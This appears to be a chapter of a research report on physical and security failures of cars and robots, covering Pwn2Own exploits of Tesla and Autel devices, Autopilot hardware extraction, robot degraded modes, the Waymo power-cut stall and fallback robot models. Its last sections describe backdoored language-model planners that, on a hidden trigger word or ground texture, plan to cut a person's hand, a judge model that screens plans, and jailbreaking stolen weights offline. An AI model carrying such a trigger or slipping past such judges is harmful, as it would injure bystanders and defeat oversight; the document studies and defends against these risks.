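On 21 January 2026, the French security company Synacktiv used NFC to break into Autel's MaxiCharger AC Elite Home 40A, a charger for electric cars. Synacktiv did this at Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest in which researchers demonstrate previously unknown flaws for prize money. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 2* (2026) says the team tapped an NFC card on the charger. The organiser, TrendAI, called the use of NFC a first for Pwn2Own.

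The charger processes a card's reply before deciding whether to accept the card, so Synacktiv did not have to imitate an authorised card. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Autel MaxiCharger AC Elite Home NFC Stack-based Buffer Overflow* (2026), a malicious reply could cause a buffer overflow and let the attacker run code on the charger. The G1 EDU's Wi-Fi set-up program had the same general kind of error. The attacker had to be physically present at the charger but did not need to log in.

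Synacktiv needed only this one flaw, according to the contest results in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026). Its entry, which included an extra challenge involving the signals on the charging connector, earned $30,000. This is strong evidence that an attacker can use a card reader to get into the computer behind it, but it comes from one charger and does not show how common such errors are in other readers.

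Distance bounding would not prevent this attack, because the attacker and the card are both at the charger. A PIN would not help either if the program read the card's reply before checking the PIN. The reader's software has to check the length of every reply before storing it, and a maker can limit the damage by giving that software few rights over the rest of the machine. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest for TrendAI, reported the flaw to Autel on 19 March and published its advisory on 15 July. Firmware V1.40.81 fixes the flaw.

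## USB and service ports on Tesla cars

Synacktiv broke into a Tesla entertainment system through a USB port the day before it broke into a car charger with an NFC card. Tesla's cars are useful for studying physical ports because trained neural networks do much of the driving when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, is on. Researchers have closely examined the computer in the car that runs these networks.

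A Tesla's entertainment system and Autopilot computer are separate machines. *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on research at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), shows them connected by Ethernet, with steering and braking on a CAN network. Someone who uses the passengers' USB port therefore starts in the entertainment system, while someone who removes the Autopilot board has physical access to the computer that drives the car.

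### The USB attack at Pwn2Own

Synacktiv combined two flaws. According to Childs, one leaked information and the other let the team write data outside its allotted memory. Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026) reports that the attack gave the team root-level access to the entertainment system. The team won $35,000. The $516,500 that some websites credit to Synacktiv was the total for all entrants that day.

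Under the Zero Day Initiative's contest rules, entrants attacked the electronics of a Model 3 or Model Y on a workbench, not a complete car. They had to use a USB port that passengers normally use, in the centre console or glovebox. The unit ran the latest software in its standard configuration, and the flaws had to be new to Tesla. Each team had three ten-minute attempts, and an attack did not count if it needed someone to approve a message on the screen.

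The finished attack took less than ten minutes, not counting preparation. That would be short enough for someone briefly left alone in a car, such as a parking attendant. VicOne notes that no other team tried the Tesla target, so the contest provides little evidence of how many people could do the same.

Tesla's entertainment system runs on Linux. Plaskett and Herrera (2026), in *Exploiting USB on a Tesla IVI with Raspberry Pi Devices*, found that it contained several publicly known flaws in Linux's USB code. One, which Google's security researchers had reported in late 2024, was still in version 2025.20.3 of Tesla's software. Attackers had already used other flaws in the same code to break into phones. As with PerfektBlue, a fix to shared software protected the car only after the carmaker had added it to its own product.

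### What the result leaves open about driving

Synacktiv did not demonstrate control of the steering, the brakes or Autopilot. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive returns to Tokyo with expanded chargers and more* (2025) explains that the prize depended on where the attacker's code finally ran. The prize was $100,000 for the gateway, $200,000 to $400,000 for control of a CAN network, and $200,000 to $500,000 for the Autopilot computer.

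A team that entered through USB could earn an extra $50,000 for keeping root access after a restart and $100,000 for controlling a CAN network. Childs's schedule lists Synacktiv's attempt at $35,000, which includes neither bonus. The team may have saved one of these capabilities for a later contest, but it would have given up a lot of money. The rules also set a separate $150,000 prize for root access to the entertainment system with none of its internal restrictions, so "root-level" may not have meant complete control of even that system.

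Earlier contests show that attackers can sometimes cross the barrier between a car's entertainment and driving systems. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) describes a fault in how the gateway handled updates, which could let an attacker who already had privileged access to the entertainment system run code on the gateway. In 2024 Synacktiv found a way to send messages on a CAN network without the entertainment system, using a flaw in how another control unit, VCSEC, processed tyre-pressure sensor data.

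Other carmakers may have weaker barriers between the entertainment unit and driver-assistance functions. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) summarises November 2026 research on three Chinese car models. The researchers manipulated driver-assistance functions by compromising only the entertainment unit's operating system.

### Why the details are still secret

Winners must immediately give the organiser a working exploit and a written explanation, and the organiser reports the flaws to the manufacturer. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, a responsive manufacturer normally has 120 days to fix a flaw before the organiser publishes an advisory, and extensions are supposed to be rare.

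In practice, the wait before an advisory is published varies. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Sony XAV-9500ES udev USB Rules Authorization Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), which covers another Synacktiv finding, appeared 132 days after Sony received the report. For a Kenwood entertainment unit from the same contest, advisories followed eight days after the patch of 21 July, according to VicOne's *From Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which covers Tesla's tyre-sensor flaw, appeared thirteen months after the report, although Tesla had already fixed the flaw in firmware 2024.14.

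The organiser does not appear to have published an advisory on the two USB flaws by early December 2026, more than ten months after the contest. Withholding the details protects owners while a fix is being prepared, but it also leaves them unable to check whether their car has the fix.

### Reading the Autopilot computer

At a hacker congress in Germany on 27 December 2023, the TU Berlin researchers showed that someone with physical access to the Autopilot circuit board could gain root access to it. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the announcement of their talk, says they could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also recovered a key, unique to each unit, that the Autopilot computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

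This kind of work requires the bare board, laboratory equipment and considerable skill, so a passenger or a parking attendant could not do it. The team did not report driving a car with altered software, but it had root access to the computer that runs the driving networks, which the USB attack of 2026 did not demonstrate.

It is less clear whether the researchers also obtained those networks. In their 2023 announcement, they say the hardware protects Tesla's machine-learning models from competitors, but they do not list the models among the things they extracted. The later slides cover the newer Autopilot board that Tesla introduced in 2023. Tesla encrypts the networks' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and decrypts them only inside protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key to the weights among the secrets an attacker can extract, though two deeper keys in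 the chip seemed to be safe. They do not say in the slides that they decrypted a complete driving network.

Shortly after the talk, *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reported that Tesla had not publicly responded. Tesla had reacted quickly to the group's previous attack, on the entertainment system, which could have let owners switch on features they had not paid for. The researchers found no additional protection against their method on the newer Autopilot board, but this doesn't show that Tesla ignored them, because the board was already on sale when they gave their talk.

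### Why carmakers keep service access

Workshops need service connections to repair cars, even though removing them all could make these attacks harder. A computer that no longer starts can't receive updates over the air, and a recall may require a workshop to load new software by cable. The car may also have to verify a replacement part's identity before the part works. The TU Berlin team's earlier attack could unlock paid features and also copy such identities, which would have made repairs easier for independent garages.

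Crash investigators need access too. In a lawsuit over a crash, Tesla said that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, according to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), which quotes the *Washington Post*. He examined a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found important data marked for deletion. He also confirmed that Tesla had received a record of the collision moments after it happened. The TU Berlin researchers, who thank the same hacker for supplying hardware, argue that locked Autopilot hardware prevents outsiders from getting camera recordings that could explain a crash.

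This is a strong argument for letting investigators read a car's data without relying on the manufacturer, which may be a party to the case. However, they do not need to be able to change the software of a car that still drives.

Right-to-repair laws limit how far a carmaker can restrict access to its cars' systems, because they give owners and independent garages access to what they need for repairs. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law requiring open remote access to a car's mechanical data. The US road-safety agency NHTSA warned in June 2023 that attackers could use such access to interfere with steering and brakes. Two months later it accepted short-range wireless access, such as Bluetooth, as a possible compromise. This would keep out attackers in another country, but researchers have used Bluetooth to break into Unitree's robots and Volkswagen's ID.4.

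Service access is a risk because an attacker can use whatever a mechanic can use. Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in another *Technical Advisory* for NCC Group, describe a USB port on the casing of Tesla's telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the mobile network. Tesla had restricted the port, but the functions it left available let someone with physical access gain root access to the unit. The researchers reported the flaw on 3 March 2025, and by 24 April Tesla was distributing an update that closed the port completely. This suggests that Tesla did not consider the port essential for servicing cars on the road.

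### How makers control who may use a port

Locking a port is the cheapest protection and stops most attackers who have only a few minutes. The telematics unit shows that a partial lock can fail, and a complete lock also blocks legitimate repairs. Locking a service port would not have prevented the Berlin attack, which did not need an open one.

A car can keep its port usable but accept only service tools or software that carry the maker's digital signature, which depends on a secret key. Morales (2026), in *2021 Honda Civic infotainment system can be jailbroken via USB*, reports that Honda's unit relied on test keys that anyone can find in the public Android software, so a person with access to the USB port could install unauthorised apps. The program that receives an update can also contain errors. Two of the seven flaws in the Kenwood unit were in its update process.

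Temporary credentials reduce the risk that a stolen signed tool keeps working for years. The technician logs in to the maker's server, which grants permission for certain tasks on one car for a limited time. A thief can do little with an expired permission, and the server records who requested it. But the garage then depends on an internet connection and the maker's continued cooperation.

European law has restricted this last protection. Fiat Chrysler's Italian company required independent garages to register and connect to its server before they could fully use the diagnostic socket. In October 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a carmaker may not impose conditions on such access that EU law does not provide for. Lawmakers can still add security conditions.

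Seals and sensors that show whether someone has opened a casing can warn the next owner, a rental company or a court that a computer may no longer be trustworthy. They do not keep anyone out, and they are of little use against someone who bought the board to copy its contents, because that person does not care whether the seal breaks.

### Altering a model and copying it

An attacker who reaches a computer with a trained model on it may be able to alter the model, and researchers have tested the effects of such changes on robots. The attacker has to write to the device and get past any check on its software to alter the model, but only has to read the device to copy it. A start-up check that rejects altered software therefore does not prevent copying. Huang and colleagues read the Go2 robot's permanent storage through its open USB port, and could also have read any unencrypted model kept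 there.

Every Tesla needs a complete copy of its driving networks and some means of decrypting them, because a moving car cannot wait for a data centre to respond or stop working in a tunnel. Separate keys for each car do not fully protect the networks from theft, because cars with the same software version can carry the same networks, and a thief needs to decrypt only one copy.

If a competitor copied the weights of Tesla's driving network, Tesla would lose part of an expensive investment. Kühnapfel and colleagues consider the weights especially exposed among Tesla's intellectual property. For other road users, the greater concern is that someone could use a copy to find images that mislead the cars. Testing images on a real car on the road is slow, and people may notice. With a copy, an attacker can test millions of images on an ordinary computer without Tesla knowing, and an image that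 misleads the copy may also mislead the cars. The slides list such "adversarial" attacks among the things outsiders could investigate.

A copy of Tesla's networks becomes less useful as Tesla replaces them, but an update cannot delete existing copies. How quickly a copy loses its usefulness depends on how similar successive versions are, which outsiders do not know.

The same difference between local and remote models applies to robots. A thief who opens a G1 that sends speech to an online language model will not find that model's weights inside. If the owner runs a language model on the robot's backpack computer, a thief can copy the weights and try harmful requests on the copy until one gets past the model's refusals, without the owner or the maker seeing the failed attempts. Many developers use models that anyone can download, and a thief who copies one of those gains only whatever training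 the developer has added.

Safety researchers want copies for some of the same reasons as attackers. Kühnapfel and colleagues say that access lets outsiders investigate privacy violations and crashes, among other things, and warn that opportunities for such independent analysis are shrinking. If carmakers end them without offering another form of access, outsiders will have to rely on the carmakers' own accounts of how their driving networks behave.

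## What a robot does when it loses its link, its operator or its model

Many robots depend on something external, such as a radio link, a person with a controller or a language model in a data centre. A *degraded mode* is the reduced behaviour a robot falls back to when one of these, or a sensor, fails. Engineers usually design degraded modes for accidental failures, but security also depends on who can command the robot while it is in one.

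### The main degraded modes

| Mode | What the machine does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | Halts and keeps its position, using power if it has to balance | It may halt in a dangerous or obstructive place |
| Controlled sit or crouch | Lowers itself, then may switch off its motors | It needs suitable ground and working control software |
| Return home | Goes back to a dock or a known place | The route may have changed, and nobody may be watching |
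| Hand over to a remote human | Waits for a person's advice, or lets that person drive | Staff can help only so many machines at once |
| Switch to a smaller on-board model | Continues with a model that runs on its own computer | The smaller model may have fewer safeguards |
| Accept an older or weaker connection | Reconnects by another radio or an older protocol | The replacement may lack encryption or a login |

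A robot can go through several fallback modes in turn. According to an older *Spot user guide*, Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot sits down three seconds after losing its wireless connection and switches off its motors after eight. Sitting is reasonable on a level floor, but the guide lists signal loss among the conditions that may cause a fall. It also tells people to stay at least 2 metres from the bottom of a staircase when Spot is at the top.

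Falling back to a weaker connection keeps the robot working but can remove protections that the normal connection has. Huang and colleagues list an obsolete Wi-Fi fallback for the Go2, but their paper doesn't show that the robot has one.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A fixed factory arm can stop safely by losing power, because it coasts or brakes to a standstill and its base keeps it upright. Machine-safety engineers call the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this kind of safe state "fail-passive" because it lasts without energy or computation. In a Siemens reference design, two monitored switches cut the power. Siemens puts the switches' rate of dangerous failure at about 1.45 per billion hours.

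A walking humanoid would fall over if it simply shut down, so to stop safely it has to keep balancing, using motors, sensors and software that may be faulty. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". Nobody has established a failure rate for the G1's balancing software that engineers could compare with the figure for the switches.

Stopping a humanoid abruptly can disturb it more than its balance controller can correct, so a harder stop is not always safer. If the robot is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down first. Sabouri rates wheeled robots' recovery from a failure as "trivial" because they can stop in place without balancing.

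Car engineers use the term *minimum risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach after a fault, such as being stopped at the roadside. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, apply the idea to the G1, where the condition is a stable standing posture with both feet on the ground. They simulated many emergency stops and trained a neural network to predict whether the robot could reach that posture from its current state. The network can also start the stop early, before the robot reaches a state from which it would fall. They limited the method to a known task and environment, so it does not show that a G1 can stop safely in other tasks or environments.

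A controlled fall is sometimes safer than trying to stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping controller for the G1 together with two programs that estimate whether a stop will succeed. If both estimates are favourable, the robot stops upright. Otherwise it damps its joints and falls. In simulation, the controller brought the robot to a stable stop from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second, and the robot could recover only up to around 2 to 3 metres a second.

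When the two programs approved a stop, they were right 99.78% of the time. They approved 3.89% of the stops that failed. If both figures come from the same trials, the programs approved only about two-thirds of the stops that would have worked. A robot that followed this rule would often go down when it could have stayed standing.

A driverless car will not fall over when it stops, but if it stops in a traffic lane it can cause a collision or block an ambulance, so it needs to find somewhere suitable to stop.

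### How far a robot travels after losing its link

A robot cannot detect a lost link instantly. It waits for a set time, the *timeout*, before it treats silence as a failure, and then it needs room to brake:

distance = speed × timeout + braking distance

A robot that walks at 1.5 metres a second, has a half-second timeout and needs half a metre to brake would travel 1.25 metres after losing its link. It would cover 0.75 metres before reacting and 0.5 metres while braking. At 2 metres a second, the G1's top speed, the same robot would travel about 1.9 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

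Ding and colleagues measured the stopping time of a real G1 EDU that was moving small cubes in a work cell. The robot lost its link in 12 trials, and each time it reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. The robot in the worked example would need about 1.2 seconds if it braked evenly, within that range. The team has not yet published a full curve of stopping distance against speed.

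A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels after losing its link, but it also makes the robot stop at ordinary gaps in the radio signal. The Siemens team could limit the timeout to 192 milliseconds partly because the robot stayed within range of one Wi-Fi access point. The physical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so a still shorter timeout would have saved little.

The cell also has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone stepping inside. Ding and colleagues estimate that the robot needs at most about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone breaks the beams. The safety standard for placing such barriers uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a person could cover up to about 1.8 metres before the robot stopped, and the cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The 1.1-second estimate applies when the radio link is working. If the link failed just as someone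 broke the beams, the timeout would raise the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

### Emergency stops sent by radio

DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes an emergency stop button at the rear of Spot that cuts power to the motors. The button works only for someone close enough to press it, so Boston Dynamics also provides a software emergency stop that works over a network.

The software stop requires one or more devices to check in regularly with the robot. If a device misses its deadline or orders a stop, the robot turns off its motors. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers a choice between cutting power immediately and having the robot try to halt and sit down first. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to use the gentler version where possible, because the robot drops if its motors suddenly lose power.

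Under this arrangement, the robot stops when it no longer receives signals, so a broken controller cannot leave it walking indefinitely. But the protection depends on the settings. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for the main device, which would be too long to help in an emergency. Since version 3.3 of the software, developers can also operate Spot without the service.

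For the G1, Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol for safety messages. It numbers the messages, checks that they arrive on time and adds a checksum, so it can detect lost, late and damaged messages. It does not prove who sent a message, so the network that carries the messages has to do that. The team did not test the system against an attacker.

A computer without a safety rating receives the G1's stop command and passes it to Unitree's balancing software. Like the stop on the G1's hand-held controller, this command offers little protection after an attacker takes over the robot. A hard-wired safety circuit would still work, but using it would make the robot fall. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to cover machines that must balance actively, but it is still a committee draft.

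### The Vision 60 and its open emergency stop

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from 27 July, describes three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found the flaws.

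The first flaw, CVE-2026-12989 (severity score 8.7), is that the robot's administration page and control functions require no login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network can watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and use its stop commands, including the emergency stop.

The second, CVE-2026-12990, is a failure to check who joins a control session. An intruder can join while the legitimate operator is connected, see the video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing. It scores 7.7 because the attack is more complex.

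The third flaw, CVE-2026-12991, also scores 8.7. The robot and its controller exchange messages without cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network can intercept and alter them. According to INCIBE, the attacker could disconnect the operator's controller and prevent the operator from regaining control. The operator could then lose access to the emergency stop while the attacker could still use it.

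INCIBE reported no fix when it published the advisory, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported none on 4 December 2026, more than four months later. INCIBE recorded no exploitation of the flaws.

The scores probably understate the physical danger because, as with the G1 EDU's Bluetooth flaw, they include only effects on the vulnerable software. INCIBE does not describe what the Vision 60 does physically after an emergency stop, so it is unclear whether a stop on a slope would make the robot fall.

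Ghost Robotics had already received a similar warning in INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which covered version 0.27.2 and also reported no solution. The most serious of the three flaws, scored 9.2, let an attacker pose as the control tablet and take full control of the robot, because the link had neither encryption nor authentication. The two advisories cover different software versions and have separate CVE numbers, but in both cases the robot did not reliably check who was sending it commands.

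### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis there stopped at intersections and waited for help. No attacker was involved.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice and does not take control of the car. The car waits in place for the answer, which usually arrives soon. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road.

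Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in the cars' requests for confirmation. Staff could not keep up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's public utilities regulator on 30 January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours, although some lights were already out at noon. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

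Waymo did not disclose in either account how many cars were waiting for confirmation at once. The nearest figure is 1,593 stops of at least two minutes over eleven hours, an average of nearly two per car. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo said the count also included some stops caused by traffic or other drivers. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve cars after at most 63 stops.

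Remote help works well when cars get into difficulty at different times. If 800 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about seven workers are busy on average. At ten questions an hour per car, the number rises to 67, and with fewer workers than that the queue keeps growing. A power cut causes this kind of surge because many cars meet the same problem at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The timeline in Waymo's filing partly supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

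Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times and in at least one case waited 53 minutes. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo attributed these delays to the same surge in requests for help. The hotline, which was the backup for a stalled car, therefore failed along with remote assistance.

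Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that staff might have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

Waymo has made two changes that directly address the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as without power, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. The second change is probably more useful because it removes much of the need for remote help. But it affects every car in the region, so Waymo has to protect the regional setting at least as carefully as an instruction to a single car.

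KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 2 March, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo's reliance on remote workers in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Although the supply of remote assistants had not kept up with demand in December, Jain said the company could increase it when demand rose.

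### Switching to a model on the robot

A robot whose language model runs in a data centre loses its planner when the connection fails. It may also lose the only part that refuses harmful tasks. A smaller model on the robot could keep it working but might not have the same safeguards.

*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced a vision-language-action model (VLA) that runs on the robot and needs no data network. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers it as a way to avoid delays and work without a connection. A robot maker could use it all the time or as a fallback for a larger model.

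Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on 30 July 2026 as one of three models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the other two as the company's main VLA, which moves the robot, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans tasks and talks to people. ER 2 also has most of the safeguards that Parada describes. Google DeepMind tests whether it refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain, and it can stop the robot when someone comes too close. On-Device 2 only produces movements.

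Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the official description of the model, recommends that developers pair it with a reasoning model that judges whether a task is safe, use separate controllers for balance and force, and add safety mechanisms in the hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* gave much the same advice for the first version.

The advice is sound but harder to follow without a connection, because Google offers ER 2 through its online services. In 2025 it relied on another online service, the Live API, to check the meaning and content of requests to the first on-device model. A robot that loses its network could therefore keep running the model that moves its arms without the one that checks whether they should move. *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, based on an interview with Parada, reported that developers would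 have to build in safety themselves. They could run a second reasoning model on the robot, but they would then have to test how well it refuses harmful tasks.

Google DeepMind also argues that On-Device 2 avoids many of the usual content risks because it produces movements, not text. This prevents insults and written instructions for making weapons, but the model could still carry out a harmful order, which is the greater concern for a robot. The company tested the model on specific robots for collisions, quality of motion and handling of unfamiliar situations, but did not publish the results in the model's description.

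No one, including Google DeepMind, appears to have published a comparison of the safeguards in a main robot model and its on-board fallback. The available comparisons measure success rates. In 2025, Google DeepMind's main model succeeded in roughly 60% to 75% of tests in unfamiliar conditions, and its on-device model in about 52% to 74%. In 2026, the company compared On-Device 2 only with its predecessor. On one robot, On-Device 2 succeeded 75.6% of the time and the older model 33.3%.

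Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* compares the safety of the new reasoning model with that of its predecessor and other leading models, but none of these comparisons shows what happens to a robot's refusals when its network fails. The ER 2 results also cannot be applied to the on-device model, because the two have different base models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says that ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, while On-Device 2 is based on the company's Gemma models.

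A useful test would give a robot the same harmless and harmful instructions with and without its connection, then record what it did. The test would have to cover the whole robot, since a VLA that never refuses may be acceptable if another onboard program reliably blocks dangerous tasks.

### The same authentication in every mode

A robot has to react when it loses its link, but it cannot authenticate the absence of a signal. Authentication therefore cannot stop an attacker from forcing the robot into a degraded mode by cutting the link. Designers can make that mode as harmless as possible and ensure that it gives nobody new permissions. Every command the robot receives after that, including a command to stop, needs the same authentication as in normal operation.

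A radio emergency stop can authenticate the controller when the operator starts work, so that a single press is enough later. Requiring a login during an emergency would take time, and the login may fail when someone is in danger. Spot's software already requires devices that can stop the robot to register before its motors start. A button on the robot's body can remain open to everyone, like the red button on a factory floor, because people have to be next to the robot to press it.

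Restarting needs at least as much care, because the robot can then move again. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays stopped until an operator has removed the cause of the stop and confirmed the restart by hand. That confirmation protects bystanders from an intruder only if the system also checks who gives it.

If a robot cannot reach the account server, it can check credentials stored on board. If it cannot verify a person at all, it should refuse new tasks from that person and stay in a safe state, even though this will sometimes inconvenience its owner. Otherwise a stranger could do more with the robot during a failure than when everything works. The same rule should apply whether the robot relies on remote advice or an on-board model.

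## Experiments with robot models that have been tampered with

If an attacker altered the planner or vision-language-action model (VLA) stored on a robot, the robot would nominally still run its maker's model, but that model would behave differently. Researchers have altered models for testing by training hidden triggers into them and by changing a few of the bits that store their weights.

### A hidden trigger in a kitchen robot's planner

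A model with a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, behaves normally until a particular word, object or situation appears. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University put such triggers into language models that plan household tasks. They presented the work at IROS, a large robotics conference, in 2026.

In their set-up, a general language model stays on a central server, and each robot has a small add-on of trained numbers that adapts the model to that robot's job. The team poisoned only the add-on, during its training. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the server's model or the robot's hardware, but can supply the training data or run the training. The attacker must also later get a trigger word into a request to the robot.

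The team tested planners built on seven open models, including GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.1 and two DeepSeek models. None of the models has more than about 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Each planner learned two trigger words. When a request contained one, the planners produced 97.3% to 100% of the steps in the attacker's plan, which was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. Without a trigger, the planners scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how free their plans were of harmful steps.

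The poisoned planners also remained about as useful as before. The team tested plans from five models in a simulated home on six tasks, such as reading a book and petting a cat. Average success was slightly higher after poisoning for all five models, for example 70.7% against 68.8% for Llama 2. Results on single tasks changed much more. Llama 2's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Two training runs can differ this way without tampering, so an owner who noticed such a change would have little reason to suspect a trigger.

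One model can hold many triggers. When GPT-2 Large held 20, the least reliable trigger still produced 98.1% of the harmful steps. This matters for detection because existing detectors mostly look for one strong link between an input and a bad output, according to Al Nahian and colleagues. In another test, two triggers in the same model led to two different harmful plans.

The physical demonstration used a UR5e robot arm with a gripper on a wheeled base, with a camera overhead. Someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The planner first had the arm place the apple on a cutting board, as a normal plan might, and then had it pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows this run and a harmless one. The team gives no success rate for the physical robot, so the demonstration shows only that a real arm can carry out such a plan. The percentages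 above describe written plans and simulated tasks.

### How often PROTEA caught harmful plans

The same group designed a defence and also presented it at IROS, according to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026). *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge that reads the robot's plan and halts it if a step looks harmful. This check does not require knowledge of the trigger.

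Some dangerous plans consist of steps that each look harmless on their own. A robot might pour detergent into a glass, do several unrelated chores, and then empty the glass into the coffee maker. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, checks the plan step by step, and records how each step changes the room.

To test PROTEA, the team took 750 ordinary household plans and made harmful versions by inserting dangerous behaviours from a list of 91. The harms included fires, poisoning, injured animals and lost valuables. Six language models judged the plans, each using both PROTEA and a simpler method in which the model read the whole plan at once.

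| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Share of alarms that were false | Harmful plans caught with PROTEA | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught hardly any more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. Judging one step at a time led them to wrongly flag actions such as approaching a bin, throwing away clean towels or switching on a second light. The other three judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, had caught only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of the harmful plans when given each plan whole. PROTEA improved their results substantially, even on plans whose harmful steps were far apart. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge.

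The team does not report what share of harmless plans the judges stopped, so it is unclear how often a household would see a false alarm. That share matters greatly when almost every plan is harmless. If a robot made 1,000 plans, one of them harmful, and its judge wrongly stopped 5% of the rest, the owner would get about 50 false alarms and at most one correct alarm, and might well switch the judge off.

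PROTEA's test plans did not come from a planner with a hidden trigger. A judge that catches inserted steps would probably flag a plan to cut someone's hand, but the team has not published a test of PROTEA against MuTRAP. The defence also depends on a trustworthy judge and a written plan, which a VLA may not produce.

### Triggers underfoot and in view

A trigger can be the feel of the ground instead of a word. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) trained a planner for a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog to respond to rough ground under the robot's feet. After the robot crossed a patch of small stones, the planner was supposed to steer it towards a cylinder that stood in for a person.

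In tests on collected data, the trigger worked in 76.25% of cases, and the planner behaved normally in 98.75% of cases without unusual contact. Knocks against walls and other misleading contacts set off the trigger 7.5% of the time. This trigger is less reliable than the Binghamton trigger words, but a filter that inspects only requests and camera images would miss it.

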